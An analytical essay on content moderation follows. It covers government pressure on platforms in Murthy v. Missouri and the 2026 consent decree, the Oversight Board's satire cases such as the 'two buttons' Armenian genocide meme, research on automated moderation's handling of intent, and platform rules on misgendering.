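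After White House pressure, Facebook's clearest changes were to its penalties. In March 2021 it promised to remove groups and pages that disproportionately promoted sensational material about vaccine risks, while acknowledging that users' own stories were often true. On 26 May, the day it dropped its ban on calling the virus man-made, it began reducing the reach of all posts by users who repeatedly shared misinformation. In August it strengthened demotions for COVID-19 posts that fact-checkers had rated partly false or missing context. None of these changes required fact-checkers to change a rating, so a post rated "missing context" kept its label but reached fewer people.

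It is less clear whether officials threatened Facebook. Slavitt wrote that the White House was "considering our options". In May the press secretary, Jen Psaki, urged platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and mentioned in the same answer that President Biden supported a robust antitrust programme. On 16 July Biden said platforms were "killing people". Days later, and shortly before the August changes, the White House communications director said the administration was reviewing Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

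That sequence is the best evidence of coercion in the case. A Facebook executive could reasonably have taken the remark about Section 230 as a warning, and the company wrote to officials that it had heard their "call for us to do more". But any company might respond to a president accusing it of killing people, even if it didn't fear a new law. Facebook also turned down several White House requests, which makes it unlikely that officials had taken over its decisions.

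The justices disagreed about why Facebook banned claims that the virus was man-made. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, noted that Facebook had announced its expanded COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, quoted a Facebook executive as saying the company removed lab-leak posts because "we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more". Facebook announced the ban 19 days after Biden took office, so early contacts missing from the court record could reconcile the two accounts. Alito took the quotation from a congressional report published in May 2024, after the Court had heard the case.

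### The injunction and the ruling on standing

Five individuals joined the suit in August 2022. Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff had sat on the Florida panel whose video YouTube removed. The others were Aaron Kheriaty, a psychiatrist who questioned vaccine mandates; Jim Hoft, who owns the news website The Gateway Pundit; and Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against mask and vaccine mandates.

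On 4 July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty of the federal district court in Louisiana issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. It barred officials at the White House and several agencies from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech. Read literally, it stopped a CDC doctor from even asking YouTube to remove a false video about vaccines.

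The Fifth Circuit narrowed the order later that year to coercion and significant encouragement. It found that the White House, the Surgeon General's Office and the FBI had probably done both. It found that the CDC and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which forwarded reports of election misinformation to platforms, had significantly encouraged removals but not coerced platforms. The court dropped the State Department and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases from the order.

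On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, a personal stake in the dispute that a court can address. They wanted an order limiting officials' future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a particular official's actions would soon lead a platform to restrict one of their posts.

Hines came closest to linking Facebook's restrictions to government pressure. In May 2022, Facebook restricted her account for sharing an article about myocarditis in vaccinated teenagers. About a year earlier, the CDC had warned Facebook about unsubstantiated claims of new side effects, but there was no evidence that the CDC had listed myocarditis among them. Facebook had also begun limiting the reach of Hines's pages in October 2020, before its contacts with the White House and most of its contacts with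 the CDC.

Even a firm link between White House pressure and Facebook's restrictions on Hines would not have been enough to justify an injunction. By the time she sued, the White House's contacts with platforms about COVID-19 had mostly stopped, so an injunction would have had little left to prevent. An order against officials also wouldn't keep Facebook from enforcing a rule it had adopted under pressure. The majority noted that past harm would have mattered much more if the plaintiffs had asked for compensation.

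Barrett also wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous". For instance, Doughty found that Twitter set up a streamlined process for the White House's "censorship requests", but the exchange he cited was about an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter.

The Court did not decide whether any official had coerced a platform, or whether the Fifth Circuit's two tests were correct. Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought the White House's conduct was plainly unconstitutional and warned that courts might now fail to stop coercion if officials were sophisticated enough about it. His warning has some merit, because users rarely learn why a platform restricted a post, and officials can stop pressing before anyone has enough evidence to sue. The majority's requirement that plaintiffs link government pressure to restrictions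 on particular posts is still reasonable, because without that link a court could blame the government for decisions Facebook would have made anyway.

### The 2026 consent decree

The case went back to Doughty, and President Trump's return to office changed the government's position. On his first day, Trump signed an executive order accusing the previous administration of censoring Americans online. On 23 March 2026, the parties signed a settlement in the form of a consent decree, which a court can enforce once a judge approves it. McFarland reported that Doughty approved it two days later. Kheriaty also says in *Finally! A Win in Missouri v. Biden* that the judge entered it.

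The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* is much narrower than either version of the injunction:

| | Doughty's injunction, July 2023 | Fifth Circuit's version, 2023 | Consent decree, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | White House, Surgeon General's Office, CDC, FBI, CISA, State Department, allergy and infectious diseases institute | White House, Surgeon General's Office, CDC, FBI, CISA | Surgeon General, CDC, CISA |
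| What they may not do | Urge, encourage, pressure or induce removals | Coerce or significantly encourage removals | Threaten punishment to get posts removed or reduced; direct or veto platforms' decisions unilaterally |
| Whose posts | Everyone's | Everyone's | The plaintiffs' |
| Result | Narrowed on appeal | Reversed in 2024 | Lasts ten years |

The decree covers only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. It protects posts by Hines, Kheriaty and Hoft, and by Missouri and Louisiana officials and agencies acting in their official capacities. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff had withdrawn from the case after taking jobs in the Trump administration. Officials may still give platforms information and say that a post is wrong, as long as they don't threaten the platforms.

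Enforcement of the decree is weak. A plaintiff who suspects a violation must first notify the agency and give it at least 15 business days to investigate and correct it. After that, the judge can order the agency to withdraw the offending statement and declare it void, but the decree does not provide for fines.

The decree oddly binds the CDC and CISA but not the White House or the FBI. The Fifth Circuit had found coercion by the White House and the FBI but only encouragement by the CDC and CISA, and encouragement remains allowed. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, argues that the agencies remain free to do what they actually did.

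The decree is also not an admission. It quotes Trump's executive order at length, but the parties agreed that nobody should treat it as evidence for any of the plaintiffs' claims. Missouri's attorney general nevertheless announced that the decree acknowledges that the Biden administration censored posts about COVID-19, the Hunter Biden laptop report and the 2020 election. DiResta points out that the passage only repeats what the plaintiffs alleged, and that the laptop report and the election both came before Biden took office. The decree only lets the plaintiffs apply for legal fees and stops the government from disputing that they won, although Legal Newsline, reporting the same announcement, wrote that the government must pay the fees.

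Kheriaty defends the settlement as the best available after the Supreme Court's ruling, and says it sets a precedent for others who face censorship. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar who advises the group that represented Kheriaty, told McFarland that future plaintiffs can cite the decree, but that it isn't binding precedent and carries less weight than a contested ruling. Volokh's description is more accurate. By March 2026 both sides wanted to condemn the Biden administration, so nobody in the case had much reason to test the evidence.

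### The "misinformation" clause and platforms' own rules

In a clause that has attracted more attention than the decree's practical terms, the parties agreed that when "government, politicians, media, academics, or anyone else" call speech misinformation, the label "does not render it constitutionally unprotected". This was already the law, and the clause cites United States v. Alvarez, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which four justices rejected any general exception to the First Amendment for false statements.

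The clause doesn't affect what a platform may do under its own rules, though the words "anyone else" might seem to include Meta, because constitutional protection is protection from the government. Meta can still decide that a post saying vaccines cause autism is harmful health misinformation and remove it. A CDC official may tell Meta that the post is false but may not threaten Meta with a lawsuit to get it removed.

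The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), issued five days after *Murthy*, explains why the platforms have this freedom. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 to limit content moderation. The Texas law barred large platforms from removing, demoting or otherwise restricting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. Under that law, Facebook could have removed all posts about vaccines, but it could not have removed only those that discouraged people from getting vaccinated.

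Justice Elena Kagan compared a platform's main feed to a newspaper's opinion page. An editor who chooses among other people's articles expresses a view about what deserves publication, and the First Amendment protects that choice. In Kagan's view, Facebook and YouTube do the same when they use their written rules to remove, label or demote posts. She mentioned their categories for misinformation, hate speech and bullying. She thought it made no difference that platforms accept nearly all posts, because a parade organiser who admits almost every group may still exclude one.

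Texas said it wanted a better balance of views. The Court replied that a state may not override private editorial choices for that purpose, and concluded that Texas would probably not succeed in enforcing its law against the platforms' main feeds. Five justices joined that part of the opinion.

The Court struck down neither law. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It did not decide how the First Amendment applies to services such as direct messaging, or to feeds based only on what users click on. But labeling a vaccine post under a platform's written policy is well within the activity the Court described.

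### Other cases since the decree

The Justice Department (2026) said it also settled a related suit by Children's Health Defense at the same time. In April 2026 it agreed to a broader decree in a case brought by The Daily Wire and others. That decree bars the State Department from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress, downgrade or fact-check Americans' protected speech. A suit against Flaherty on behalf of people who say vaccines injured them was still pending as of March, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance (2026).

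Hines and Hoft did worse in a separate suit against academic researchers who had studied misinformation and flagged some posts to platforms. By July 2026 Doughty had dismissed it for lack of standing, following the Supreme Court's reasoning in Murthy, according to Masnick in *murthy v. missouri*. Masnick has long been a harsh critic of the judge, but he quotes the ruling at length. Nineteen of the researchers' reports concerned The Gateway Pundit. The platform acted on some, but in other cases it found no violation or had already labelled the post. These mixed responses suggest that platforms did not routinely obey outsiders' reports, though a report from a university is much less threatening than a call from the White House.

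### What Meta and Alphabet said later

Zuckerberg's August 2024 letter to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, supports part of the plaintiffs' account. He wrote that Biden administration officials had pressed Meta over COVID-19 posts, including humour and satire, which fits the argument over the meme. The letter does not establish the plaintiffs' claim that the government was responsible for the platforms' decisions, because a company can come under pressure and still decide for itself. Kheriaty therefore goes too far in treating it as an admission that everything the plaintiffs alleged was true.

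Alphabet's lawyers made a similar claim in September 2025, writing that officials had pressed the company about pandemic videos that broke none of YouTube's rules. If so, the officials wanted more than stricter enforcement of those rules.

Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, answered in October with testimony from Alphabet's staff, in a letter published by the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025). The committee had interviewed 20 employees, and by Raskin's account none described coercion. A senior trust and safety executive did not recall YouTube changing its vaccine policy in 2021 because of pressure from the administration, and a vice-president could not recall any official threatening the company over COVID-19. Raskin added that Trump was still president when YouTube adopted its first rules on COVID-19 vaccine claims.

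The testimony deserves weight because lying to the committee would have been a crime, while the lawyers' letter was unsworn. But several witnesses said only that they could not recall any coercion, and Raskin chose the extracts. Most of the questions also concerned threats or coercion, whereas the lawyers wrote that officials had "pressed" the company, so the two accounts conflict less than Raskin suggests.

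Raskin says Alphabet wrote the letter to placate Trump. YouTube's settlement with Trump days later included $22 million for a White House ballroom, and Meta, Disney and Paramount had already settled with him. The timing is suspicious but circumstantial, and Raskin was still asking Alphabet for documents that might show a promise or a threat. His explanation fits Zuckerberg's letter less well because that letter predates the 2024 election, although Meta had reasons to please a Republican chairman even then. The messages Facebook staff wrote in 2021 are better evidence than either letter because the staff were not writing to satisfy a later administration.

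The Trump administration also tries to influence moderation. *A Lawsuit Settlement Highlights Trump's Hypocrisy on Government Meddling With Social Media* (Sullum, 2026) argues that it has reversed the demand, insisting in the name of fairness that platforms carry posts they would rather reject. The consent decree does little to prevent this, because its ban on threats covers only threats meant to get posts removed or reduced. A separate clause, which forbids the three agencies to direct or veto platforms' decisions unilaterally, might cover an order to restore a plaintiff's video. Even where the decree doesn't apply, an official who threatened YouTube for refusing to carry a video would probably violate the First Amendment under the reasoning in Moody.

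## The "two buttons" meme: hate speech, cruelty or satire

Most disputes over a category involve no government official. On 24 December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a cartoon in a comment. By the end of the day, Facebook had removed the comment under one category, changed the category without telling the user, and rejected the user's appeal. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which in 2021 ordered Facebook to restore the comment.

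The cartoon was a version of a popular meme, "two buttons" or "daily struggle", in which a sweating figure has to choose between two red buttons. The user had replaced the figure's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." A thinking-face emoji came before the picture.

The Ottoman Empire massacred and deported Armenians from 1915 onwards, and the Turkish government denies that this was genocide. The joke is that the two buttons contradict each other, because nobody can deserve something that never happened. But the second button is also a hateful sentence about Armenians, which is mostly what a reader who missed the joke would see.

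### Three decisions in one day

A user in Sri Lanka reported the comment as hate speech. Two reviewers then assessed it in quick succession and chose different categories, according to the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme*.

One reviewer chose the hate speech policy, which barred posts that called an ethnic or national group criminals. Facebook counted terrorists as criminals. The other reviewer chose the "cruel and insensitive" policy, which barred mocking victims of serious physical or emotional harm. Facebook recorded the second reviewer's choice and told the user that the comment broke that policy.

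Facebook later told the Board that this was the wrong rule, because the policy applied only to posts that depict or name a real victim, and the cartoon did neither. When the user appealed, Facebook kept the comment down but reclassified it as hate speech because of the button about terrorists. It did not tell the user about the change.

| Step | Category | What the user learned |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Hate speech | Nothing |
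| Second reviewer | Cruel and insensitive | The comment broke the cruel and insensitive policy |
| Appeal to Facebook | Hate speech | Nothing about the new category |
| Oversight Board | Hate speech, but with an exception | The full reasoning, and the comment came back |

Facebook's review tools made this kind of confusion more likely. Reviewers could record only one violation per post, according to Meta's account of the case (2023). The standard tool also had them decide whether a post broke the rules before they recorded which rule it broke, according to Facebook's civil rights audit of July 2020. A reviewer who sees the words "terrorists that deserved it" can therefore decide to remove the comment and then look for a rule that it breaks.

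Facebook had already tested the opposite order, in which reviewers answer a series of questions before making a decision. Reviewers found it easier to apply, and the company planned to introduce it for all posts flagged as hate speech in North America. It is unclear whether either reviewer was using this order that December.

### Arguing against the wrong rule

The user needed a different defence for each category. The user could have answered the charge of cruelty by pointing out that the cartoon neither showed nor named a victim, which Facebook accepted. That argument would not have helped against a charge of hate speech. The user would instead have needed the exception for condemning hatred, and so had to show that the hateful sentence was someone else's and that the cartoon condemned it.

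The user told the Board that the comment was not meant to offend and pointed out "the irony of a particular historical event". They added that humour is subjective and that historical events should not be censored. This is a reasonable reply to an accusation of laughing at the dead, but the user did not say whom the cartoon was mocking, which a hate speech reviewer most needed to know.

A minority of the Board faulted the user for not properly explaining what the humour was supposed to express. The user might well have explained it better if Facebook had named the right rule.

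The Board found that the wrong notice breached two human rights standards: people must be able to find out which rule limits their speech, and to learn the real reason for a decision against them, including when that reason changes. The Board recommended that Facebook tell users when it moves a post to another category and let them appeal again.

Both categories led to removal, so the appeal didn't change the result, which may be why Facebook didn't mention the change of category. But once the comment was classified as hate speech, it could be restored only under an exception, and the user didn't know they needed one.

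### Each button alone, then the whole cartoon

The Board first judged each sentence separately. Facebook had decided that "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" was a negative generalisation but not a direct attack on Armenians. Its ban on denying or distorting a genocide covered only the Holocaust. The company justified this limit by citing rising antisemitism, widespread ignorance about the Holocaust and the advice of outside experts. Meta's current list of harmful stereotypes still includes Holocaust denial but not the denial of any other genocide.

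The Board agreed with Facebook that the statement "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it" broke the hate speech rule, and it would break the current rule too.

When each sentence was judged separately, a post ridiculing denial of the genocide was removed because the ridicule required quoting a worse statement. Oddly, a post that sincerely denied the genocide could normally have stayed up.

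The Board then considered the cartoon as a whole, and its members split. The majority said that people normally use this meme to expose a contradiction, not to endorse the options on the buttons. They found the user's intention clear enough from the flag, the sweat, the thinking face and the Turkish government's known position. In their view, the user was attributing both claims to that government to condemn them, so the exception for condemning hatred applied. They added that satire would lose much of its effect if people had to announce what they meant.

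It also saw no benefit to Armenians in removing a comment that took their side. Turkish authorities had long punished people who denounced the atrocities. Turkish courts had convicted Hrant Dink, a journalist of Armenian origin, of demeaning Turkish identity, and an assassin killed him in 2007.

The minority thought the user might have endorsed the two statements. They argued that satire can be ambiguous, but its target must be clear. In an earlier case, Facebook had said it would remove images of blackface unless the user clearly indicated that they meant to condemn the practice or raise awareness of it. The minority wanted the same standard here because the words could hurt the descendants of people who died and might encourage discrimination against Armenians.

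The majority read the cartoon better. The format mocks the character sweating over the buttons, so a person who sincerely believed either statement would have had little reason to use it. Facebook largely ignored what the picture adds to the statements when it argued that the character could reasonably be seen as either condemning or embracing them.

The majority's reasoning is weaker where it confidently reads the flag as the Turkish government, since a flag can also stand for a people. The user had posted the cartoon on a secular page about religion, under a picture of someone in a niqab with the words "Not all prisoners are behind bars", which has nothing to do with Armenia. Some readers could have taken the cartoon as a jibe at Turks in general. That reading would still not make it an attack on Armenians, which was Facebook's only ground for removing it.

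### The unpublished satire exception

The majority thought a second exception, for satire, could also have covered the comment. The user could not have relied on it, because Facebook had left it out of the Community Standards.

Facebook used to have a broader exception for humour. The civil rights auditors asked the company to drop it because it had no clear definition and depended on each reviewer's sense of what was funny, so reviewers risked applying it inconsistently and far too often. Facebook agreed, and later told the Board that it could not write a definition of "funny" that worked across millions of decisions.

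Facebook kept a narrower exception for satire, which it defined as content that uses irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity "with the intent to expose or critique people, behaviors, or opinions", especially on political, religious or social issues. The content did not have to be funny, but it had to aim to criticise something wider in society.

The public audit included this definition, but users would not have found it in the rules. Facebook's statement on the case did not help, because the company said there that it did not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire", which contradicted what the auditors had recorded several months earlier.

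In June 2021 Facebook promised to publish its satire exception. Engadget's *Facebook will add 'satire exception' to its community standards* reported that this was the only firm commitment the company made in response to the ruling. The published version is narrower than the internal definition because the post must mock the offending part itself or attribute it to someone else. The "two buttons" cartoon easily qualifies because it attributes the sentence about terrorists to Turkey and mocks Turkey for it.

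Meta has also softened the wording of the exception for condemning hatred. In 2020 the rules required people to "clearly indicate their intent". The current rules require only that the intention is clear, which makes it easier for a joke without a caption to qualify. Meta still reserves the right to remove a post if the intention is unclear.

### Notices, appeals and a satire framework

In 2022 Meta began naming the specific policy in notices about hate speech, bullying and harassment, and dangerous organisations, according to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* (2024). Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) reports that between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, the share of eligible removals that came with a notice rose from 81 to 90 percent on Facebook and from 79 to 95 percent on Instagram. These figures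 exclude spam and some other removals that Meta considers ineligible for a notice.

The error of December 2020 would not have shown up in these numbers. Meta counts all notices sent, whether or not they named the right rule, so the notice Facebook sent that user would count as a success. Meta also gives no figure for posts that changed category on appeal.

Meta's option to explain a post in an appeal, introduced in 2023, addresses what went wrong more directly. In February 2024, users made about seven million appeals, and eight in ten of those users added an explanation. Of those who did, one in five said they had posted "to raise awareness" and one in three chose "it was a joke", which is roughly 1.9 million appeals. The Board describes all seven million as appeals over hate speech, but Meta does not limit the total to that category, so some of the posts described as jokes may have been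 removed under other rules.

"It was a joke" is an odd option to offer because Meta abolished its exception for humour in 2020, so choosing it doesn't necessarily give reviewers a reason to restore the post. "To raise awareness" does correspond to an exception in the rules. Neither organisation has published how often reviewers accepted either explanation, so it is unclear whether the option helps.

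Facebook was more cautious about who judges satire. It drew up a satire framework after more than 20 consultations with academics, journalists, comedians and satirical publications, among others. They said that intent is key but hard to assess, and that true satire does not "punch down", meaning attack people with less power. Facebook gave the framework to its regional and escalation teams but not to ordinary reviewers. It worried that more escalations would slow reviewers down and compete with cases involving the most severe harm.

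That is a sensible way to ration scarce attention, but it would have done little for the Turkish cartoon. Neither reviewer who saw it seems to have been in doubt, and a reviewer who is sure a post is hate speech has no reason to send it to a specialist. The Board had asked Facebook to put appeals based on an exception at the front of the queue for human review, and Facebook replied in 2021 that it needed time to consider this. It already ranked appeals partly by the size of a post's audience, which would not favour a comment under a post with 260 views.

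### Two later mistakes

In July 2023, after Meta had published the satire exception, a user posted an invented X conversation on Instagram. In it, a fictitious account made inflammatory claims, including that the Ku Klux Klan "never did anything wrong to black people" and that Hitler did not hate Jews. The conversation showed X's owner, Elon Musk, replying, "Looking into this…". Meta removed the post under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, which covers Hitler and the Klan.

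The user explained that they wanted to criticise Musk for engaging with extremists on his platform. According to the Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire*, Meta restored the post only after the Board took up the appeal. Meta's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) concedes that the claims would break the rules on their own, but reasons that placing them next to Musk's reply suggests satire aimed at Musk. The Board's majority had read the two buttons meme in almost the same way. Meta could apply this reasoning once specialists reviewed the post, but getting that review was difficult.

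The appeal option had not reached Instagram when the user posted, so it does not explain this failure. The satire framework should have helped. Meta had told the Board that it had put proper procedures in place, but the Board said it could not verify this because Meta had published no evidence of it.

The other mistake came in August 2024, during the US presidential campaign. A Facebook user posted an altered poster for the 1994 comedy *Dumb and Dumber*, with the faces of Vice-President Kamala Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz, replacing the actors'. As in the original, the two were grabbing each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed it under a bullying and harassment rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings".

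Meta restored the post after the Board asked about it, reasoning that pinching a nipple through clothing is not sexual activity. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections*, published two weeks before the vote, called the picture a "commonplace satirical image" that anyone would recognise immediately. It said the mistake raised serious concerns about how Meta judged posts during elections. According to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's handling of a satirical image*, a spokesperson said Meta had "mistakenly removed" the post but did not explain how that had happened.

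Meta and the Board agreed on the result for different reasons. The Board was worried about satire, while Meta decided only that the image was not sexual enough. Meta's *Depiction of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) doesn't mention satire. The difference would have mattered if the poster had shown something Meta considers sexual. The satire exception probably would not have protected it, because the user was mocking Harris and Walz, not the sexual gesture. The Board also had good reason not to want an unlimited satire exception. It had earlier ruled that two AI-generated nude images of public figures broke the same bullying rule, and their creators could have called those images satire too.

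By August 2024 Facebook users could say in an appeal that a post was a joke, yet Meta restored this one only after the Board intervened. Publishing the satire exception and adding a box to the appeal form had not solved the problem. Two cases are too few to tell how often Meta gets satire wrong, particularly since the Board publishes this type of short decision only when Meta has admitted a mistake. The three removals also fell under three different policies, so better training on hate speech alone would not have prevented all of them.

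### Judging intent at scale

The reviewers of the Turkish cartoon needed to recognise a meme, know something about Turkish politics and guess what a stranger meant. Automated systems used to be even less equipped to do this. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2024) reviewed models and training data for detecting online abuse and found that they were typically not designed to capture intent, although platforms' policies often depend on it.

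Software also fails to distinguish using hateful words from mentioning them. Someone who writes that they deleted a comment calling an ethnic group dumb has mentioned an insult without making one, but a classifier may react to the words alone. The Turkish cartoon raises the same problem in an image. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues that this failure leads systems to suppress people answering hate speech, and that teaching models the distinction helps.

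Large language models draw on far more knowledge of the world, but researchers have found similar errors in them. In *Moderating Harm* (2025), models reviewing YouTube comments flagged jokes and rhetorical questions as abuse, including a remark that another user "ain't even real". They tended to be strict when they weren't given the rest of the conversation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that models that process images and text together gave too much weight to keywords and missed irony and coded hate. Some reached the right answer through bad reasoning, which makes a high accuracy score less reassuring.

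A model can also misclassify an offensive meme as benign. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) describes a system that judged a meme about Donald Trump to be benign, although the dataset labelled it offensive. The researchers concluded that the system had given too much weight to the satire and to Trump's status as a public figure. But Meta's rules allow some posts that are offensive to a president, so treating the meme as benign might have been the right moderation decision.

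That mismatch is common in much of this research. *Harm or Humor* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, asked whether a video contained anything "sensitive, offensive, or harmful" and allowed only the answers "harmful" or "safe". Under that test, a model should call the two buttons meme harmful because one button carries an offensive sentence. A platform also has to decide whether the post uses the sentence to criticise somebody, and a model could score well on the test but still be bad at judging this.

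Current models are stronger than most of those in these studies. The "two buttons" meme very probably appears thousands of times in a current model's training data, and the model can explain Turkey's position on the genocide, which a hurried reviewer may not know. I would expect such a model to judge the cartoon correctly if instructed to consider who is mocking whom.

Software still has to pass doubtful posts to human moderators. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) relays a Guardian report that layoffs have cut some of Meta's moderation groups by half or two-thirds. If those cuts reach the regional and escalation teams, fewer people will be available to apply the satire framework.

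### Satire as cover for abuse

If a platform restored every post whose author called it a joke, it would soon be unable to enforce its hate speech policy. The auditors objected to the humour exception for this reason, and the people Facebook consulted on satire warned that humour can be an effective way to spread hateful ideas. Tens of thousands of users a day claim they were joking, and some of them are surely using that as an excuse.

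The advice that satire should not punch down works for a cartoon about a government, but in many disputes people disagree about who holds the power, as they did when the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, joked about a transgender official. The published test is better because a reviewer can apply it to the post itself, by checking whether the offensive part belongs to the target of the joke.

Even that test has a gap, because anyone can invent a hateful sentence, attribute it to an opponent and call the result criticism. The Turkish cartoon exaggerated a position its target held, and the Musk post was too crude an imitation of X to fool many people. A realistic fake has neither safeguard, yet Meta cited the "satirical" nature of a faked video of a Scottish councillor as one reason for not labelling it, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician*.

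## Posts about transgender people: harassment, satire or political debate

Much of the dispute over posts about transgender people concerns misgendering, which means referring to a transgender person as a gender they don't identify with, and deadnaming, which means using the name they had before their transition. Twitter used to treat a tweet that called a transgender woman a man as hateful conduct. Meta handles such posts mainly under its bullying rules. People who post them often describe them as satire or as one side of a political argument. Since 2022, Twitter's new owner, Meta's policy staff and the Oversight Board have each helped decide which category these posts fall into.

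### The Babylon Bee's joke

In March 2022 USA Today named Rachel Levine, a transgender woman and the US assistant secretary for health, one of its Women of the Year. The Babylon Bee, a conservative Christian satire site, responded by naming her its "Man of the Year" and tweeted the headline on 15 and 16 March. The article gave Levine's former name and called her a man throughout, according to ChurchLeaders' *The Babylon Bee Founder, Editor-in-Chief Locked Out of Twitter for ‘Hateful Conduct’*.

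Twitter locked the Bee's account, which had more than 1.3 million followers. Twitter's notice cited the rule against threatening or harassing people over characteristics including gender identity. Since 2018 the full policy had also banned "targeted misgendering or deadnaming of transgender individuals", a rule that fitted the tweet more closely.

Twitter offered to restore the Babylon Bee's account 12 hours after the site deleted the tweet, The Washington Times (2022) reported. Seth Dillon, the site's chief executive, refused. He argued that Twitter could have deleted the tweet itself but wanted the site to "bend the knee and admit that we engaged in hateful conduct", as quoted in PinkNews' *Christian ‘satire’ site claims it’s being ‘censored’ after Twitter ban* (2022). The New York Post had been in a similar position in 2020, and both accounts stayed locked for longer because the publishers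 would not accept Twitter's classification of their tweets.

Dillon defended the tweet in two ways that don't fit together well. Dillon (2023) told Congress that it was a joke aimed at an award that insulted "real women everywhere", which would make USA Today the target. But at the time Dillon also declared that "Truth is not hate speech", according to CBN's *'Truth Is Not Hate Speech'* (2022). A satire exception usually protects people who don't mean the offensive thing they write. The tweet took the form of satire but expressed a political opinion that Dillon plainly held, so Meta's version of the exception would not have helped the Bee.

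The tweet fairly clearly violated Twitter's policy as written, because it deliberately misgendered a named transgender person. The better objection is to the policy itself, which gave Levine, a senior official, the same protection as a private individual. Twitter's public-interest exception covered tweets by officials but not jokes about them. Meta's bullying policy does not protect adult public figures from misgendering, so the joke would probably have stayed up on Facebook.

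### Twitter's rule before and after the sale

Elon Musk was a fan of the Babylon Bee. Soon after Twitter locked the Bee's account, Musk's former wife Talulah Jane Riley texted him about it, according to Christianity Today (2022). It is unclear how much the episode influenced his decision to buy Twitter, which he did in late October 2022. The Bee still could not tweet on 9 November. On 18 November Musk announced that its account was back, although the Bee had never agreed to delete the joke.

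Musk reinstated the Babylon Bee without changing the rule. The ban on targeted misgendering stayed in Twitter's hateful conduct policy until April 2023, so for about five months the Bee could tweet freely even though its joke still broke the written rules. If Twitter had locked out a less famous user for the same joke that winter, that user could reasonably have called it unfair but could not have cited a rule in an appeal.

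In April 2023 Twitter deleted the sentence on misgendering and deadnaming from its hateful conduct policy. Gender identity remained on the list of protected characteristics, so the company could still act against threats or slurs. In June, Musk said that refusing to use someone's preferred pronouns was at most rude.

In early 2024, X (formerly Twitter) again adopted a rule on misgendering and deadnaming, this time in its abuse and harassment policy. X would reduce the visibility of posts that purposely misgendered someone or used their former name, but only after hearing from the person concerned. Conservative users objected, and Musk attributed the rule to a court judgment in Brazil. By March, X had limited the rule to cases "where required by local laws".

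The early 2024 version of X's rule was a compromise worth taking seriously. It treated misgendering as a wrong to one person rather than an attack on a group, let that person decide whether to complain, and demoted posts instead of deleting them. It applied worldwide for only a few weeks. Under the March wording, whether misgendering counts as harassment depends on the country. X may demote a post where a law or court requires it, but an American who repeats the Babylon Bee's joke about a neighbour normally breaks no rule on pronouns. The neighbour would have to show other abuse, such as a threat.

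### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

Meta rewrote its hateful conduct policy on 7 January 2025. Zuckerberg argued that earlier efforts had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no error rates or examples of overreach, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

Meta still treats gender identity as a protected characteristic, but it has changed what counts as an attack. The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) sets out the old and new rules. Meta no longer bans denying that a protected group exists, which it had ranked among the most serious violations. It also widened an exception to its ban on calls for exclusion. Previously, people could argue for excluding others by gender only from health and support groups. Now they can also argue for excluding them from bathrooms, sports and some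 schools.

The change that drew the most attention concerned insults. Meta generally forbids users from calling people mentally ill because of a protected characteristic, but it now allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Meta cites "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality" and the casual use of words like "weird".

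| Statement | Likely result before 7 January 2025 | Likely result after |
|---|---|---|
| "Trans people don't exist" | Removal | Stays up |
| "Trans people are mentally ill" | Removal | Stays up |
| "Keep trans women out of women's bathrooms" | Removal, unless specialists saw it | Stays up |
| "Keep trans girls out of girls' races" | Stays up, under unpublished guidance | Stays up, under a published exception |
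| "Ban trans people from cafés" | Removal | Removal |

Part of the rewrite made Meta's existing practice public. Meta had already told reviewers in internal guidance to allow calls to exclude transgender people from sports. Only specialist staff could allow calls to exclude them from bathrooms, so the result depended on whether someone escalated the post. The Board reasonably welcomed the publication of these exceptions, since users can't follow or invoke a rule they have never seen.

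#### What the word "political" does

Most exceptions, including the one for newsworthiness, require somebody to look at the particular post. The allowance for allegations of mental illness instead applies to every post that makes such an allegation, because Meta has already decided that gender and sexual orientation are subjects of political and religious debate.

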